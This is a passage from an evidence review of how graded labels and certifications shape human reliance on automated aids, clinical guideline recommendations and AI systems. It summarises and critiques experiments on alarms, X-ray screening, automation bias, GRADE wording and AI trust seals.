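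Wiczorek and colleagues noticed that participants had in effect reduced the four stages to two, by treating amber like red and yellow like green. This suggested that a two-state alarm with its threshold between yellow and amber might work just as well. In a later experiment in the same laboratory, with 60 participants, it worked better. Everyone with this stricter alarm made a repair after every alarm and never after a green light. They missed fewer faults than participants with any of the other systems, even though the stricter alarm missed about seven of the 30 faulty containers and the others missed only one.

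This seems to favour a pass-or-fail label over a graded one, but the stricter alarm's threshold was close to the point where the payoffs made a repair worthwhile, so obeying it was the best policy. Someone for whom a missed fault was ten times as bad would need a different threshold. A graded label lets overseers with different stakes set different thresholds, although the experiments suggest that they may not set them very well.

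The group with the stricter alarm also comes close to being a test of over-trust at the top of a scale. These participants accepted all their green containers, although about one in ten was faulty. They were right to, because they had no way to check and a repair would usually have been a mistake.

Alarms with more than four stages may add little benefit. *The more the better?* (Balaud and Manzey, 2015) reports an experiment in which 48 participants made more correct decisions with four or five stages than with three, but there was no significant difference between four and five.

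### Experiments with little or no benefit

The evidence from other laboratories is less favourable. The 1988 experiment by Sorkin and colleagues had only four participants, who performed a tracking task while judging whether a set of four numbers contained a signal. Sorkin and colleagues concluded that likelihood alarms can improve how people divide their attention between tasks without necessarily adding to attentional load. According to Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, the alarms improved performance on the alerted task when tracking was difficult but did not affect tracking.

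Wickens and Colcombe expected a clearer benefit in their two experiments, published in 2007. In each, 12 student pilots kept a cursor on target, as a stand-in for flying, and watched a small traffic display for aircraft that would pass within three miles. A two-level system either gave a conflict alert or stayed silent. A three-level system added a "maybe" alert for aircraft that would pass three or four miles away, which were the hardest to judge.

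The extra level didn't improve conflict detection in either experiment. In the first, tracking error was about 7% higher with three levels than with two. In the second, three-level visual alerts slowed responses when tracking was difficult. Researchers in the Berlin laboratory have questioned whether this was a likelihood alarm, since its levels depended on how close an aircraft would come. The objection is reasonable, although about half of the "maybe" cases were conflicts.

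Silence was also much less reliable than in the chemical plant. In the first experiment, 7 of the 25 aircraft that produced no alert on the three-level system were conflicts. For the second experiment, Wickens and Colcombe lowered the alert threshold, which cut the two-level system's misses from 10 to 4 and raised its false alerts from 10 to 16. The new group of pilots detected conflicts much better, with a d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89, and also tracked more accurately. Wickens and Colcombe think the pilots could pay more attention to flying because silence had become more reliable, but they can't fully explain the jump in detection.

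If they are right about attention, making the safe tier more dependable may be worth some extra false alarms. But Colcombe's dissertation, which covers four experiments with similar displays, reports that systems with more false alarms made people worse at tracking and at a memory task, and that three-stage alerts didn't make up for this.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey raised the cost of checking and found no advantage for graded alarms over two-state alarms. This is surprising, because graded alarms show which checks to skip and so should be especially useful when checks are expensive. Graded alarms can clearly help, but it's hard to predict from the Berlin results when they will.

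### X-ray screening with a "safe" tier

Zhou (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, tested a scale much closer to an assurance label, with two grades of safety and two of danger. Graduate students searched X-ray images of baggage for knives, guns and other forbidden items, with nine seconds per image. In one block of 100 images, an automated aid marked each bag "safe", "possible safe", "warning" or "danger". In another, it used only "safe" and "danger".

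The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group, and participants knew the figure for theirs. Thirty bags in every 100 contained a forbidden item. From the expected number of bags in each tier, the share with a forbidden item was as follows:

| Message | 70% reliability | 80% reliability | 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger | 69% | 77% | 89% |
| Warning | 41% | 44% | 43% |
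| Possible safe | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Safe | 9% | 5% | 2% |
| "Safe" on the two-message display | 16% | 10% | 5% |

Splitting the verdicts cut the error rate of "safe" by about half or more at every level, because the doubtful bags moved to "possible safe". An ideal screener would do at least as well with four messages as with two, but the screeners in the 90% group did considerably worse with four.

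Zhou measured their performance by d′, calculated from their decisions as

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. At 90% reliability, the aid flagged 90% of the bags with forbidden items and 10% of the others. Since z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28, its d′ was 2.56. With four messages, the screeners' average was only 1.87, which is what someone would score by catching about 82% of the forbidden items and wrongly flagging about 18% of the other bags. With two messages, they beat the aid by about 11%. At 70% and 80% reliability, the difference between the displays was not significant.

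This result implies that the screeners overruled quite a few correct verdicts of "safe" or "danger". Over-trust can't explain it, because a screener who accepted every verdict would have scored about the same as the aid. The doubtful messages can't fully explain it either, because only 16 bags in 100 had one, and someone who tossed a coin for those and followed the aid on the rest would still have a d′ of about 2.4. Zhou suggests that the extra messages caused stress and confusion, and estimates that most participants would have scored about 2 without any help, though the experiment didn't test this. If the estimate is right, the 90% group did roughly as well with the four-message display as they would have done by ignoring it.

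But each group had only six people. The difference between the two displays at 90% reliability was about 1.0, and the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.4 to 1.6, which includes both a moderate effect and an enormous one. One confused person could also change a group's average a lot. If one had scored zero, the other five would have averaged 2.24. The same people used both displays, which makes that comparison fairer, but Zhou's broader claim that graded alarms suit less reliable systems also depends on comparing different groups of six.

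The exclusions are another concern. Zhou recruited 21 people and analysed 18, but explains only one of the three removals, saying that the participant was less accurate than the aid. That is a questionable reason to exclude someone from a study whose main finding is that a group performed worse than the aid. Zhou acknowledges the small sample, the use of students and a much higher rate of forbidden items than at a real checkpoint.

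Zhou also tried hiding the bags marked "safe" on the two-message display, so that participants had to skip the top tier and could inspect only bags marked "danger". At 90% reliability, three forbidden items per 100 bags would get through uninspected, yet participants in that group gave this arrangement their highest trust ratings, though only their ratings of its reliability differed significantly from those of the other displays. Participants in the 70% group found it unacceptable and said they felt they had to check every "safe" image carefully. Participants' attitudes therefore varied with the aid's error rate, but Zhou doesn't report decisions by tier, so the experiment can't show how often they missed a weapon in a bag marked "safe".

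### Following a reliable aid when it is wrong

Experiments on automation bias come closer to testing what happens when a verdict that is nearly always right turns out to be wrong. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 engineering students supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid gave a diagnosis and offered to make the repair. Participants could check the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows. The experimenters warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them always to check it.

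At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Nine of the 44 participants who had never seen it fail accepted the wrong diagnosis, but only two of the 44 who had seen one earlier failure did. The number of earlier correct diagnoses made no significant difference. Among those who had never seen the aid fail, six accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones and three after twenty. This doesn't support the idea that people gradually stop checking as successes accumulate, at least within a few hours.

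After an early failure, participants needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their original level of trust. Their checking stayed high throughout, even as their trust recovered. They checked 97% of the relevant readings, compared with 92% for people who had not seen a failure.

Five of the 11 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five couldn't correctly recall what they had seen. Three, for example, remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". A record of which scripts an engineer opened would therefore overstate how many the engineer had checked. For the same reason, the model's assumption that checks are equally good in every tier probably overstates how good they are in the top tier.

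### Training with failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether trainers can make people more careful with an automated aid by letting them see it fail. The participants were 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded for not following instructions. In a spacecraft simulation, the aid raised an alarm when something broke and then diagnosed the fault. The experimenters told all participants that the aid might fail and that they should check it. For half of them, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults during training.

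In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth and the thirteenth. It detected the fourteenth but misdiagnosed it.

| | Warned only | Warned and trained with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
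| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

This result is the most relevant one here for the top of an assurance scale, because overlooking a fault when no alarm has sounded is the same kind of error as accepting a bad script because its label is "proven". Four in five people who had only been warned made the error the first time, which supports the view in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that instructions don't prevent automation bias. People trained with real failures did much better. The warned-only group caught up by the second fault the alarm missed, presumably because they had learned the same thing from the first, but in a real plant overlooking that first fault could be expensive.

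The training didn't improve how participants handled diagnoses. Both groups checked about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and about three-quarters of participants followed the wrong diagnosis at the end. Those who caught it had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, while those who followed it had checked 49%. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper that had the opposite pattern, in which training with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but didn't make them monitor the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

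People evidently learn to distrust the specific function they have seen fail, which is sensible if the others are reliable. So showing an engineer some sound scripts labelled "failed" would probably not make them check the "proven" ones more often. To do that, the training would have to include bad scripts labelled "proven".

It is harder to say how many errors training should include. The trained group saw the aid miss two faults in ten, and its "all clear" was wrong far more often than a good top-tier label would be. An engineer who sees bad "proven" scripts that often in training may expect the same at work and read all 600 in a batch that contains only three bad ones. The experiments also lasted only hours, so they can't show whether the extra vigilance would persist through months in which every "proven" script turned out to be fine.

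## Randomised trials of graded recommendations with doctors

Most people in the alarm experiments were students who were new to the system they were supervising. Doctors are more like the engineer with the queue, because they have expertise, too little time, and a steady supply of graded advice that they can follow, check or ignore. Several research groups have given doctors the same evidence with different labels, or with and without a recommendation. The label often changed what doctors said they would do, but these trials can't show whether patients would have been better off.

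### One child, four grading systems

García, Alvarado and Gaxiola (2011), in *Grading recommendations in clinical practice guidelines*, gave 216 paediatricians and trainees in Mexico the case notes of a child with diarrhoea. The doctors marked their preference for using the drug racecadotril on a 10 cm scale before and after reading a recommendation. The evidence was the same for everyone, but each doctor saw it graded under one of four systems, chosen at random.

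| Grading system | Average change in preference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 2.18 cm | 1.48 to 2.88 |
| Scottish Intercollegiate Guideline Network | 0.31 cm | −0.41 to 1.05 |
| Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, Oxford | 0.08 cm | −0.52 to 0.69 |
| National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence | 0.04 cm | −0.68 to 0.77 |

Only the GRADE version clearly changed the doctors' preferences. An ideal decision-maker would have reached the same point on the scale after reading any of the four versions, so either the GRADE group moved too far or the other groups didn't move far enough.

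Several features of GRADE could explain the difference. A GRADE recommendation states what doctors should do and how firmly the panel advises it, whereas a system that mainly ranks evidence leaves doctors to work out the action themselves. GRADE summaries also often give the benefits and harms in absolute numbers. If the Mexican version did, its readers received extra information as well as a different label.

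Codes may also confuse readers. *ENGINE*, a project on the future of medical guidelines, points out that different systems might label evidence "II-2, B", "C+, 1" or "strong evidence". In *Symbols were superior to numbers for presenting strength of recommendations*, Akl, Maroun and colleagues (2007) tested codes on 84 people in a community health education programme. With symbols, 74% understood the strength of a recommendation, compared with 14% with numbers. The participants were members of the public, though, and the Mexican doctors reported only a small difference in clarity between the systems. Researchers would have to change one feature at a time to find out which mattered.

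García and colleagues conclude that GRADE had the most influence on the doctors' decisions, but this doesn't show that it improved them. Cochrane's *Racecadotril for acute diarrhoea in children* (2019) reviewed seven trials and found that the drug may reduce the risk that rehydration fails, but that its effects on the number of bowel movements and how long the diarrhoea lasts are uncertain. So even eight years later, it was hard to tell how far the doctors' preferences should have moved.

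### Strong advice on very weak evidence

Some critics think panels shouldn't make recommendations when the evidence is poor. Neumann, Alonso-Coello and colleagues (2018), in *Do clinicians want recommendations?*, tested what recommendations add in such cases. They recruited doctors at educational meetings in 10 countries, mostly in teaching hospitals. Of the 687 people who attended, 496 completed the survey.

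Each doctor considered two cases where the certainty of the evidence was low or very low. Each was randomly assigned either two cases for which a real panel had made a strong recommendation or two with weak recommendations. For one case, they saw a table of the evidence and the panel's recommendation. For the other, they saw the table and a written summary of the same evidence instead of the recommendation, so that both versions took about the same amount of reading.

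The researchers tested understanding with four questions about the patient's risk without treatment, the effect of treatment, the margin of error and the certainty of the evidence. They also asked how the benefits compared with the harms and, for the strong recommendations, whether the doctor would use the treatment.

| Case and recommendation | All four questions right, with and without the recommendation | Benefits "clearly outweigh" harms, with and without | Choice in line with the panel's, with and without |
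|---|---|---|---|
| Oseltamivir for avian flu (strong, for) | 39%, 39% | 29%, 10% | 79%, 54% |
| Aspirin for people prone to blood clots but without symptoms (strong, against) | 25%, 32% | 5%, 5% | 91%, 85% |
| More potassium in the diet (weak) | 40%, 43% | 7%, 3% | Not analysed |
| Compression stockings for long journeys (weak) | 44%, 57% | 49%, 56% | Not analysed |

The recommendation for oseltamivir, an antiviral drug, had a large effect on doctors' choices. The aspirin recommendation had a much smaller effect, partly because most doctors already agreed with the panel.

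Recommendations didn't improve understanding in any of the four cases, and for stockings they seem to have made it worse. Doctors may read a table less carefully when somebody has already told them the answer. But the group without the recommendation also had the written summary, which may have helped them. There was also about an 8% chance that at least one of the four comparisons would show a difference this large by luck.

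Among the doctors who answered the question, 86% of those given strong recommendations and 81% of those given weak ones preferred to have a recommendation alongside the evidence.

### Better practice or over-trust?

Neumann and colleagues argue that recommendations make "optimal practice" more likely, because without them some doctors don't act on their own judgement. Among doctors who saw only the evidence on oseltamivir, 84% thought the benefits outweighed the harms at least slightly, but only 54% would have prescribed it. Among those who also saw the recommendation, 83% thought so and 79% would have prescribed it. The recommendation mainly narrowed the gap between doctors' opinion of the drug and their willingness to prescribe it.

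Panels intend strong recommendations to work this way. *A guide for health professionals to interpret and use recommendations in guidelines* explains that strong recommendations remove the need to review the evidence carefully with each patient. Andrews, Guyatt and colleagues (2013) add in *GRADE guidelines* that doctors will rarely study the evidence as thoroughly as a panel does, but must still advise their patients when it is poor. They therefore encourage panels to make recommendations even on poor evidence, but say that these will inevitably be weak, unlike the one for oseltamivir.

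A critic could object that Neumann and colleagues define good practice as agreement with the panel. Ten of the researchers belong to the group that develops GRADE, and the trial didn't test whether the panel was right. Only 39% of doctors in each group understood the evidence, yet the share who thought the benefits clearly outweighed the harms nearly tripled when they saw the recommendation. They may have taken firm advice as a sign of strong evidence, even though the evidence was labelled very low quality. Lima and colleagues point out that a panel unsure of a treatment's benefits and harms is unlikely to be confident about the balance between them.

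However, the increase from 10% to 29% may be a response to the remarks that came with the recommendation rather than to its label. Schünemann, one of the researchers, showed the exact text in a talk about the trial. The remarks explained that avian flu kills a high proportion of patients and that doctors had no known effective alternative. Both points are good reasons to think more highly of the drug, and the written summary for the other group mentioned neither. The other three cases show no clear change in how doctors judged the balance of benefits and harms.

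A strong recommendation could be sensible here even though the evidence was weak. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that oseltamivir works against avian flu, and that if it does, it saves five patients in every 100. Giving it to 100 patients would then save one life on average, which is worth a lot of minor side effects.

Andrews and colleagues describe how doctors once followed recommendations to give pregnant women diethylstilbestrol to prevent miscarriage. The risks to the children turned out to include cancer and infertility.

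To decide between the two readings, researchers would need to know how often strong recommendations based on weak evidence are right, and how much harm the wrong ones do. Suppose a recommendation raises the share of doctors who choose the panel's option from 54% to 79%, whether or not the panel is right. If following bad advice is as harmful as ignoring good advice, the recommendation helps on average when panels are right more than half the time. If following bad advice is three times as harmful, panels have to be right more than 75% of the time. The follow-up studies of GRADE don't show how often panels are right, because they tested whether findings held up rather than whether the advice was correct.

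Researchers could test whether a panel's graded recommendations help doctors choose better treatments by using old medical questions that later trials have settled. They could show doctors the evidence from before those trials, with or without the panel's recommendation at the time, and count how often each group chose the treatment that proved better. The questions would have to include some that the panel got wrong.

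### Decisions about real patients

The doctors in these trials answered questions about imaginary patients, so they faced no worried families and nobody suffered if they chose badly. *Impact of a GRADE-based medical question answering system on physician behaviour* (Izcovich, Criniti and colleagues, 2015) reports a trial on a hospital ward in Buenos Aires that avoids part of this problem.

A doctor trained in evidence-based medicine attended the ward's morning meetings and noted questions about current patients' treatment or tests. After each meeting, this doctor searched the literature for up to two hours and wrote a short summary of the evidence with a strong or weak recommendation. The researchers randomised 124 questions. The treating doctors received the summary within two to four hours for half of them, and an administrator filed it away for the rest. The 14 doctors on the ward didn't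 know about the study, and two clinicians who didn't know which summaries had been delivered checked what the doctors did.

When doctors received the summary, 79% of decisions agreed with the recommendation, compared with 44% when they didn't. About one in three summaries therefore changed a decision, so doctors act on graded advice outside a survey. But the control group got neither the evidence nor the advice, so the trial can't separate the effect of the label from that of the evidence.

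Strong and weak recommendations had similar effects.

| Recommendation | Decisions in agreement, summary delivered | Decisions in agreement, summary filed away |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 19 of 22 (86%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Weak | 30 of 40 (75%) | 17 of 40 (43%) |

Izcovich and colleagues take this to mean that doctors used the information as much when the advice was weak as when it was strong. Doctors aren't meant to follow weak recommendations for every patient, so 75% is a reasonable figure, although the similar use could also be a sign that they ignored the grade. The result would still be poor if they followed the advice for the wrong patients, and the records of their decisions can't show whether they asked patients what they wanted.

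The trial also recorded patient outcomes and found no significant differences between the groups. Within six months, 10 of the 60 patients in the group with delivered summaries had died, compared with 7 of 60 in the other group. Eight patients in the first group and 10 in the second went into intensive care. These numbers are far too small to be informative. With a death rate of 7 in 60 in the comparison group, a trial would need about 360 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a halving of deaths, and about 2,700 in each to detect a reduction of a fifth.

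Izcovich and colleagues argue that better use of evidence is a reasonable stand-in for better care. But they admit that nobody had validated the system that produced the recommendations, and a single doctor wrote them all under time pressure. About 70% of the recommendations rested on low or very low quality evidence. If some of the advice was wrong, the increase from 44% to 79% includes some decisions that the summary made worse.

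### How doctors read "strong" and "weak"

Doctors need to know what a recommendation's grade means to follow it sensibly. Panels have tried different wordings. In *"Might" or "suggest"?*, Akl, Guyatt and colleagues (2012) compared three pairs of wordings among medical residents in Canada and the United States. The pairs, with the strong wording first, were "we recommend" and "we suggest"; "clinicians should" and "clinicians might"; and "we recommend" and "we conditionally recommend". Of the 441 residents, 341 replied. Each saw one strong and one weak recommendation in the same style and chose a course of action.

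No wording was clearly the best. Which one worked better depended on the recommendation's strength and whether it was for or against a treatment. But most residents responded to strong recommendations in ways that suited weak ones. By the panels' standard, they under-used the top tier, the opposite of what the critic of Neumann and colleagues would fear.

*Evidence-informed language* (Griebenow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) shows how much interpretations of the same wording vary. In this survey, 1,081 doctors and 539 medical students in German-speaking countries estimated how many of 100 eligible patients they would treat under each of GRADE's four kinds of recommendation. The survey didn't mention any particular disease or treatment.

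| Recommendation | Average number treated | Standard deviation | Felt unable to give a number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, for | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| Weak, for | 46 | 25 | 26% |
| Weak, against | 19 | 22 | 26% |
| Strong, against | 7 | 21 | 16% |

Respondents clearly distinguished the grades, but they read "weak" as weaker than its meaning in GRADE. A weak recommendation for a treatment means that most well-informed patients would choose it, so doctors should expect to treat more than 50 in 100. The vast majority of doctors gave figures between 30 and 80, so a patient's treatment could depend heavily on which doctor they saw. On the ward in Buenos Aires, doctors followed 75% of weak recommendations, which suggests that they respond differently to the word when they are treating a patient and have a summary of the evidence.

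Griebenow and colleagues regard the missing numbers as a sign that doctors don't understand weak recommendations well. Some respondents may think every medical decision is too individual for a number, they say, but this can't be the whole explanation because more people declined to answer for weak recommendations than for strong ones. But one would expect that pattern from people who understand the grades, because the right choice under a weak recommendation depends on the patient, and the survey didn't describe one.

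Readers can also misunderstand words that describe evidence. The survey asked respondents to compare statements that used "causes", "is associated with" or "could" to link a drug to longer life. Some journal editors use "associated with" to signal weaker evidence from studies that weren't randomised, but only 48.5% of respondents read it as weaker than "causes", while 87.3% read "could" as weaker than "causes".

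Codes work even less well. In *Multilayered and digitally structured presentation formats of trustworthy recommendations* (Brandt, Vandvik and colleagues, 2017), doctors in Lebanon, Norway, Spain and the UK saw a recommendation about vitamin D graded "2B". The 2 means the recommendation is weak, and the B means the evidence is of moderate quality. Only 13% knew what the 2 meant, and 42% knew what the B meant. Guessing among the four possible answers would have given 25%, so the 2 misled doctors, even though the recommendation began with "We suggest", the usual wording for a weak recommendation.

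Before any explanation, 40% of the doctors agreed that they fully understood the difference between strong and weak recommendations. After one slide explaining it, 80% agreed. The increase is encouraging, but the question measured confidence rather than understanding, and only 89 doctors answered it the second time, compared with 158 the first.

In the randomised part of the study, doctors read a recommendation about blood thinners in either a standard text format or a new one that showed the recommendation's strength in words and colours and let them click for details. When they saw both formats at the end, 72% preferred the new one. With the new format, 72% understood the recommendation correctly, compared with 58% with the standard one, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Almost all the doctors chose an appropriate treatment with either format. Brandt and colleagues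 note that the doctors may already have known what to do, so the result doesn't show that they could have relied on the label in an unfamiliar case.

### Separate labels for certainty and advice

Merging the strength of advice and the certainty of evidence into one grade might prevent confusion between them, but it would have misdescribed about a quarter of the questions on the ward in Buenos Aires. There, 19 of the 44 strong recommendations rested on low or very low quality evidence, and 11 of the 80 weak ones rested on moderate or high quality evidence.

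The same evidence can support opposite recommendations. Andrews and colleagues describe two panels in one guideline project that used the same trial to compare aspirin with clopidogrel, a more expensive drug. The panel on strokes recommended clopidogrel because it placed a high value on a small reduction in strokes. The panel on diseased arteries in the limbs recommended aspirin because it placed a high value on avoiding large costs for a small benefit. A doctor who saw only the recommendations might think the panels disagreed about the facts. If the doctor also saw the evidence grade and the panels' reasons, they could decide which values fit the patient.

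Some guidelines already show both the certainty of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation. The *Joint Clinical Practice Guideline on Benzodiazepine Tapering* does this, and uses "clinicians should" for strong recommendations and "clinicians can consider" for conditional ones. *Clinical practice guideline recommendation summaries for pediatric oncology health care professionals* describes a format that researchers revised over many rounds of interviews. The format states the strength in the title and explains it immediately below, then puts the panel's reasons on one side and the evidence on the other. The version for conditional recommendations took 33 interviews to finish, compared with 28 for strong ones.

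The word "weak" is a particular problem, because readers can think it describes the evidence or means they can ignore the advice. Andrews and colleagues therefore let panels use "conditional", "discretionary" or "qualified" instead. They also suggest using symbols as well as words and making an explanation of the grades easy to find.

The case for separate labels so far rests mostly on reasoning, not trial results. None of these trials compared two separate grades with a single merged one, and the doctors who saw the oseltamivir recommendation were shown both grades. Separate labels let a careful reader notice that a strong recommendation is based on weak evidence, but a hurried reader may still miss it.

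## Experiments with labels on AI systems and their output

Researchers have mostly tested AI labels on members of the public, whereas the doctors in the GRADE trials were professionals reading advice in their own field. Most of these AI labels describe a whole system, such as a program that screens job applications, rather than a single answer or script. Many of the experiments measured only trust, by asking people for their opinions. Labels often improved those opinions but had less effect on what people did. Once people had watched a system succeed or fail, they judged it mainly by what they had seen.

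### Certification and stated trust

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, ran what seems to be the first study of whether a certification label makes the public trust an AI system more. Each of the 302 participants in Switzerland picked one high-stakes use of AI, such as medical diagnosis or hiring, and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. They rated their trust in both systems from 0 to 100, then read about a certification label and rated the systems again as if each had earned it. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for the high-stakes systems and from 67 to 73 for the low-stakes ones.

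Everyone who rated a system twice learned about a label in between, so some of the increase may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to find. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by showing a label to some people and not to others. It described a fictional system called MyJob, which decides which job applicants get an interview. In the first of three experiments, with 128 people, the label raised trust in the system's competence by about one point on a seven-point scale. The effect was two points in the second experiment, with 232 people, and 0.8 in the third, which had 846 participants and also covered low-stakes systems such as music recommendations. The labels also made people more willing to use the systems. But nobody used any of them, so the experiments can't show whether the systems deserved the extra trust or whether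 anyone would have checked them less.

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, found that seals generally didn't change people's trust in an AI system, but trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. This could partly explain why de Almeida and colleagues found more support for labels, because they told participants that a specialist foundation had awarded the label after a panel of experts checked the system. But people who trust institutions may also be more willing to trust AI in general, so a more respected issuer wouldn't necessarily have made the seals increase trust.

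People also seem to care whether the issuer is independent. Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, who stressed that auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they audit. In another online experiment, consumers seemed to approve more of non-profit certifiers than of commercial ones.

### A formally verified financial adviser

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, came closest to testing the top tier of the engineer's scale. They asked 520 people, split into four groups, to imagine investing inherited money through an adviser. Three groups had an automated adviser. The first was told nothing about its quality, the second read that a reliable agency had certified its processes as unbiased, and the third read that a formal proof showed that it took account of customers' investment preferences. The fourth group had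 a certified human adviser.

The kind of assurance had almost no effect on trust. It affected only how well people thought they understood the adviser. The researchers had expected trust to be lowest with no information and highest with the proof.

Participants also decided how much money to hand over, which is a measure of reliance. The median was €65,000 for the verified adviser, compared with €50,000. The researchers present this difference only as a description of the data. Their abstract also gives the total available as €10,000, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. People may hand more money to a verified adviser without reporting more trust in it, but this is weak evidence that they do.

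One reason for the result may be that few people know what a formal proof is. In the study by Wischnewski and colleagues, participants understood verification seals less than any other kind, even though they wanted verification most. A label that means little to people can't make them over-trust a system. An engineer who knows how proofs work could react more strongly to the word "proven" or be more careful about what the proof covers, and these experiments can't show which.

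Even specialists can overstate what a proof shows. Tausch and colleagues give the example of proving that an adviser always recommends a low-risk portfolio to a risk-averse customer, then write that a system that passes such a test "can be employed in real world safely". But an adviser could follow every customer's preferences and still charge them twice or buy the wrong shares.

### What the seals covered

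The label in the Swiss study certifies that a digital service meets 35 criteria in four categories: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The criteria include encrypting data and keeping the service running, but the label includes no measure of how often the AI is right. Trust still rose in all six uses that participants could choose, including medical diagnosis, where patients presumably care most about accuracy.

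Some of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed noticed that the label gave no accuracy figures. One wanted it to show that the AI had been right 99% of the time rather than 80%, and others worried that the omission could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also misunderstood some of the label's terms. Eleven of the 12 had roughly the right idea of "security", but only two understood "fair user interaction" as the label's designers meant it.

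A longer label can make people more trusting instead of more careful. In their second experiment, de Almeida and colleagues compared a simple label with one that also listed seven principles of trustworthy AI. The list raised trust in the system's competence by a further 0.55 points, although both labels stood for the same certification. The extra text listed only good qualities. A statement of scope would also list what the label doesn't cover, such as other processors or multithreaded programs, and might well lower trust.

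Merging several qualities into one grade can hide the one that matters. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) studied AI labels that look like refrigerator energy labels. One example gives a small image-recognition model an A and a larger one a C.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade | A | C |
| Images classified correctly | 63% | 81% |
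| Energy per image (watt-seconds) | 0.61 | 1.64 |

The small model makes about twice as many mistakes but gets the better grade because the overall score also rewards speed and low energy use. Someone who looked only at the letter grade would pick the less accurate model, although the label also shows the separate figures and the software lets users change how much each one counts.

Fischer and colleagues showed the labels to 16 people with varying experience of AI. The interviewees thought labels would help non-experts make decisions, but disagreed about whether developers should certify their own models. The study didn't measure reliance, so it can't show how many people would have judged by the letter alone.

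### How people read a missing label

In the engineer's queue, "unverified" means there is no finding. People may read it differently, and how they read it seems to depend on what other labels they have seen.

In *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2025) asked 102 people to rate their trust in a smart fridge and a voice assistant, first without a label and then with labels showing low, intermediate or high data security and privacy. Trust rose with each level, so people understood the order of the grades. They trusted the unlabelled products about as much as those with the intermediate grade. Pfeuffer calls this unjustified because participants had no information about the unlabelled products. But without information, the middle of the scale is a reasonable guess if most products are average.

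Participants in that experiment gave their first ratings before they had heard of the labels. People who have already seen a certified system may judge an uncertified one more harshly. In their third experiment, de Almeida and colleagues asked all participants to rate a system described as not having received a certification label. Those who had already seen a certified system rated its competence at 3.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 among those who had not, and were less willing to use it.

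In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines and found that people believed the headlines without warnings more than they did when no headlines had warnings. Some readers presumably took a missing warning to mean that a headline had passed a check. The effect disappeared when the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified, which made it clearer that nobody had checked the unmarked ones.

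Part of this effect reflects good reasoning. In the earlier example, 33 of the 1,000 actions were wrong. If the tool displays only some of its verdicts, the error rate among the unmarked actions depends on which verdicts it displays.

| Verdicts on display | Unmarked actions | Errors among them | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 33 | 3.3% |
| "Failed" only | 980 | 21 | 2.1% |
| "Proven" only | 400 | 30 | 7.5% |
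| "Proven", "enforced" and "failed" | 130 | 13 | 10% |

An engineer is right to trust unmarked actions more when the tool shows only warnings and less when it shows only proofs, but wrong to assume that every unmarked action has passed a check. The 130 unverified actions have an error rate of 10% in every row, but in the second row they can't be told apart from 850 safer ones. The tool should therefore label them "unverified" instead of leaving them blank, ideally with the reason, such as that the check ran out of time. These experiments don't show whether people would then treat the label as a mild form of "failed".

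People can also apply a label to things it doesn't cover. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) tested labels that mark images in online posts as AI-generated. An image's origin doesn't determine whether the claim next to it is true, but participants' judgments of the claims matched the paper's prediction for people who simply rely on the label. For posts with human-made images, the results pointed the same way but were not statistically significant.

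### Does a seal protect a system after it makes mistakes?

Evidence suggests that certifying an AI system makes customers less loyal when it makes a mistake. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the AI consultancy OwnYourAI of a 2026 paper by Wischnewski, Scharmann and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. The researchers compared certified with uncertified systems, and reliable with unreliable ones.

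Before using the AI, participants trusted it more if it was certified, with an average rating of 3.53 compared with 3.19. They also reported slightly less vigilance, at 3.67 compared with 3.87. After they had used it, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on either rating, and the AI's reliability mattered most. The certificate had raised their expectations, so they felt more let down by an unreliable AI if it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust.

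Participants with an unreliable AI followed its correct advice more often if it was certified. OwnYourAI presents this as more appropriate reliance, but the measure counts only how often participants followed correct advice, so someone who accepted all the AI's advice would get a perfect score.

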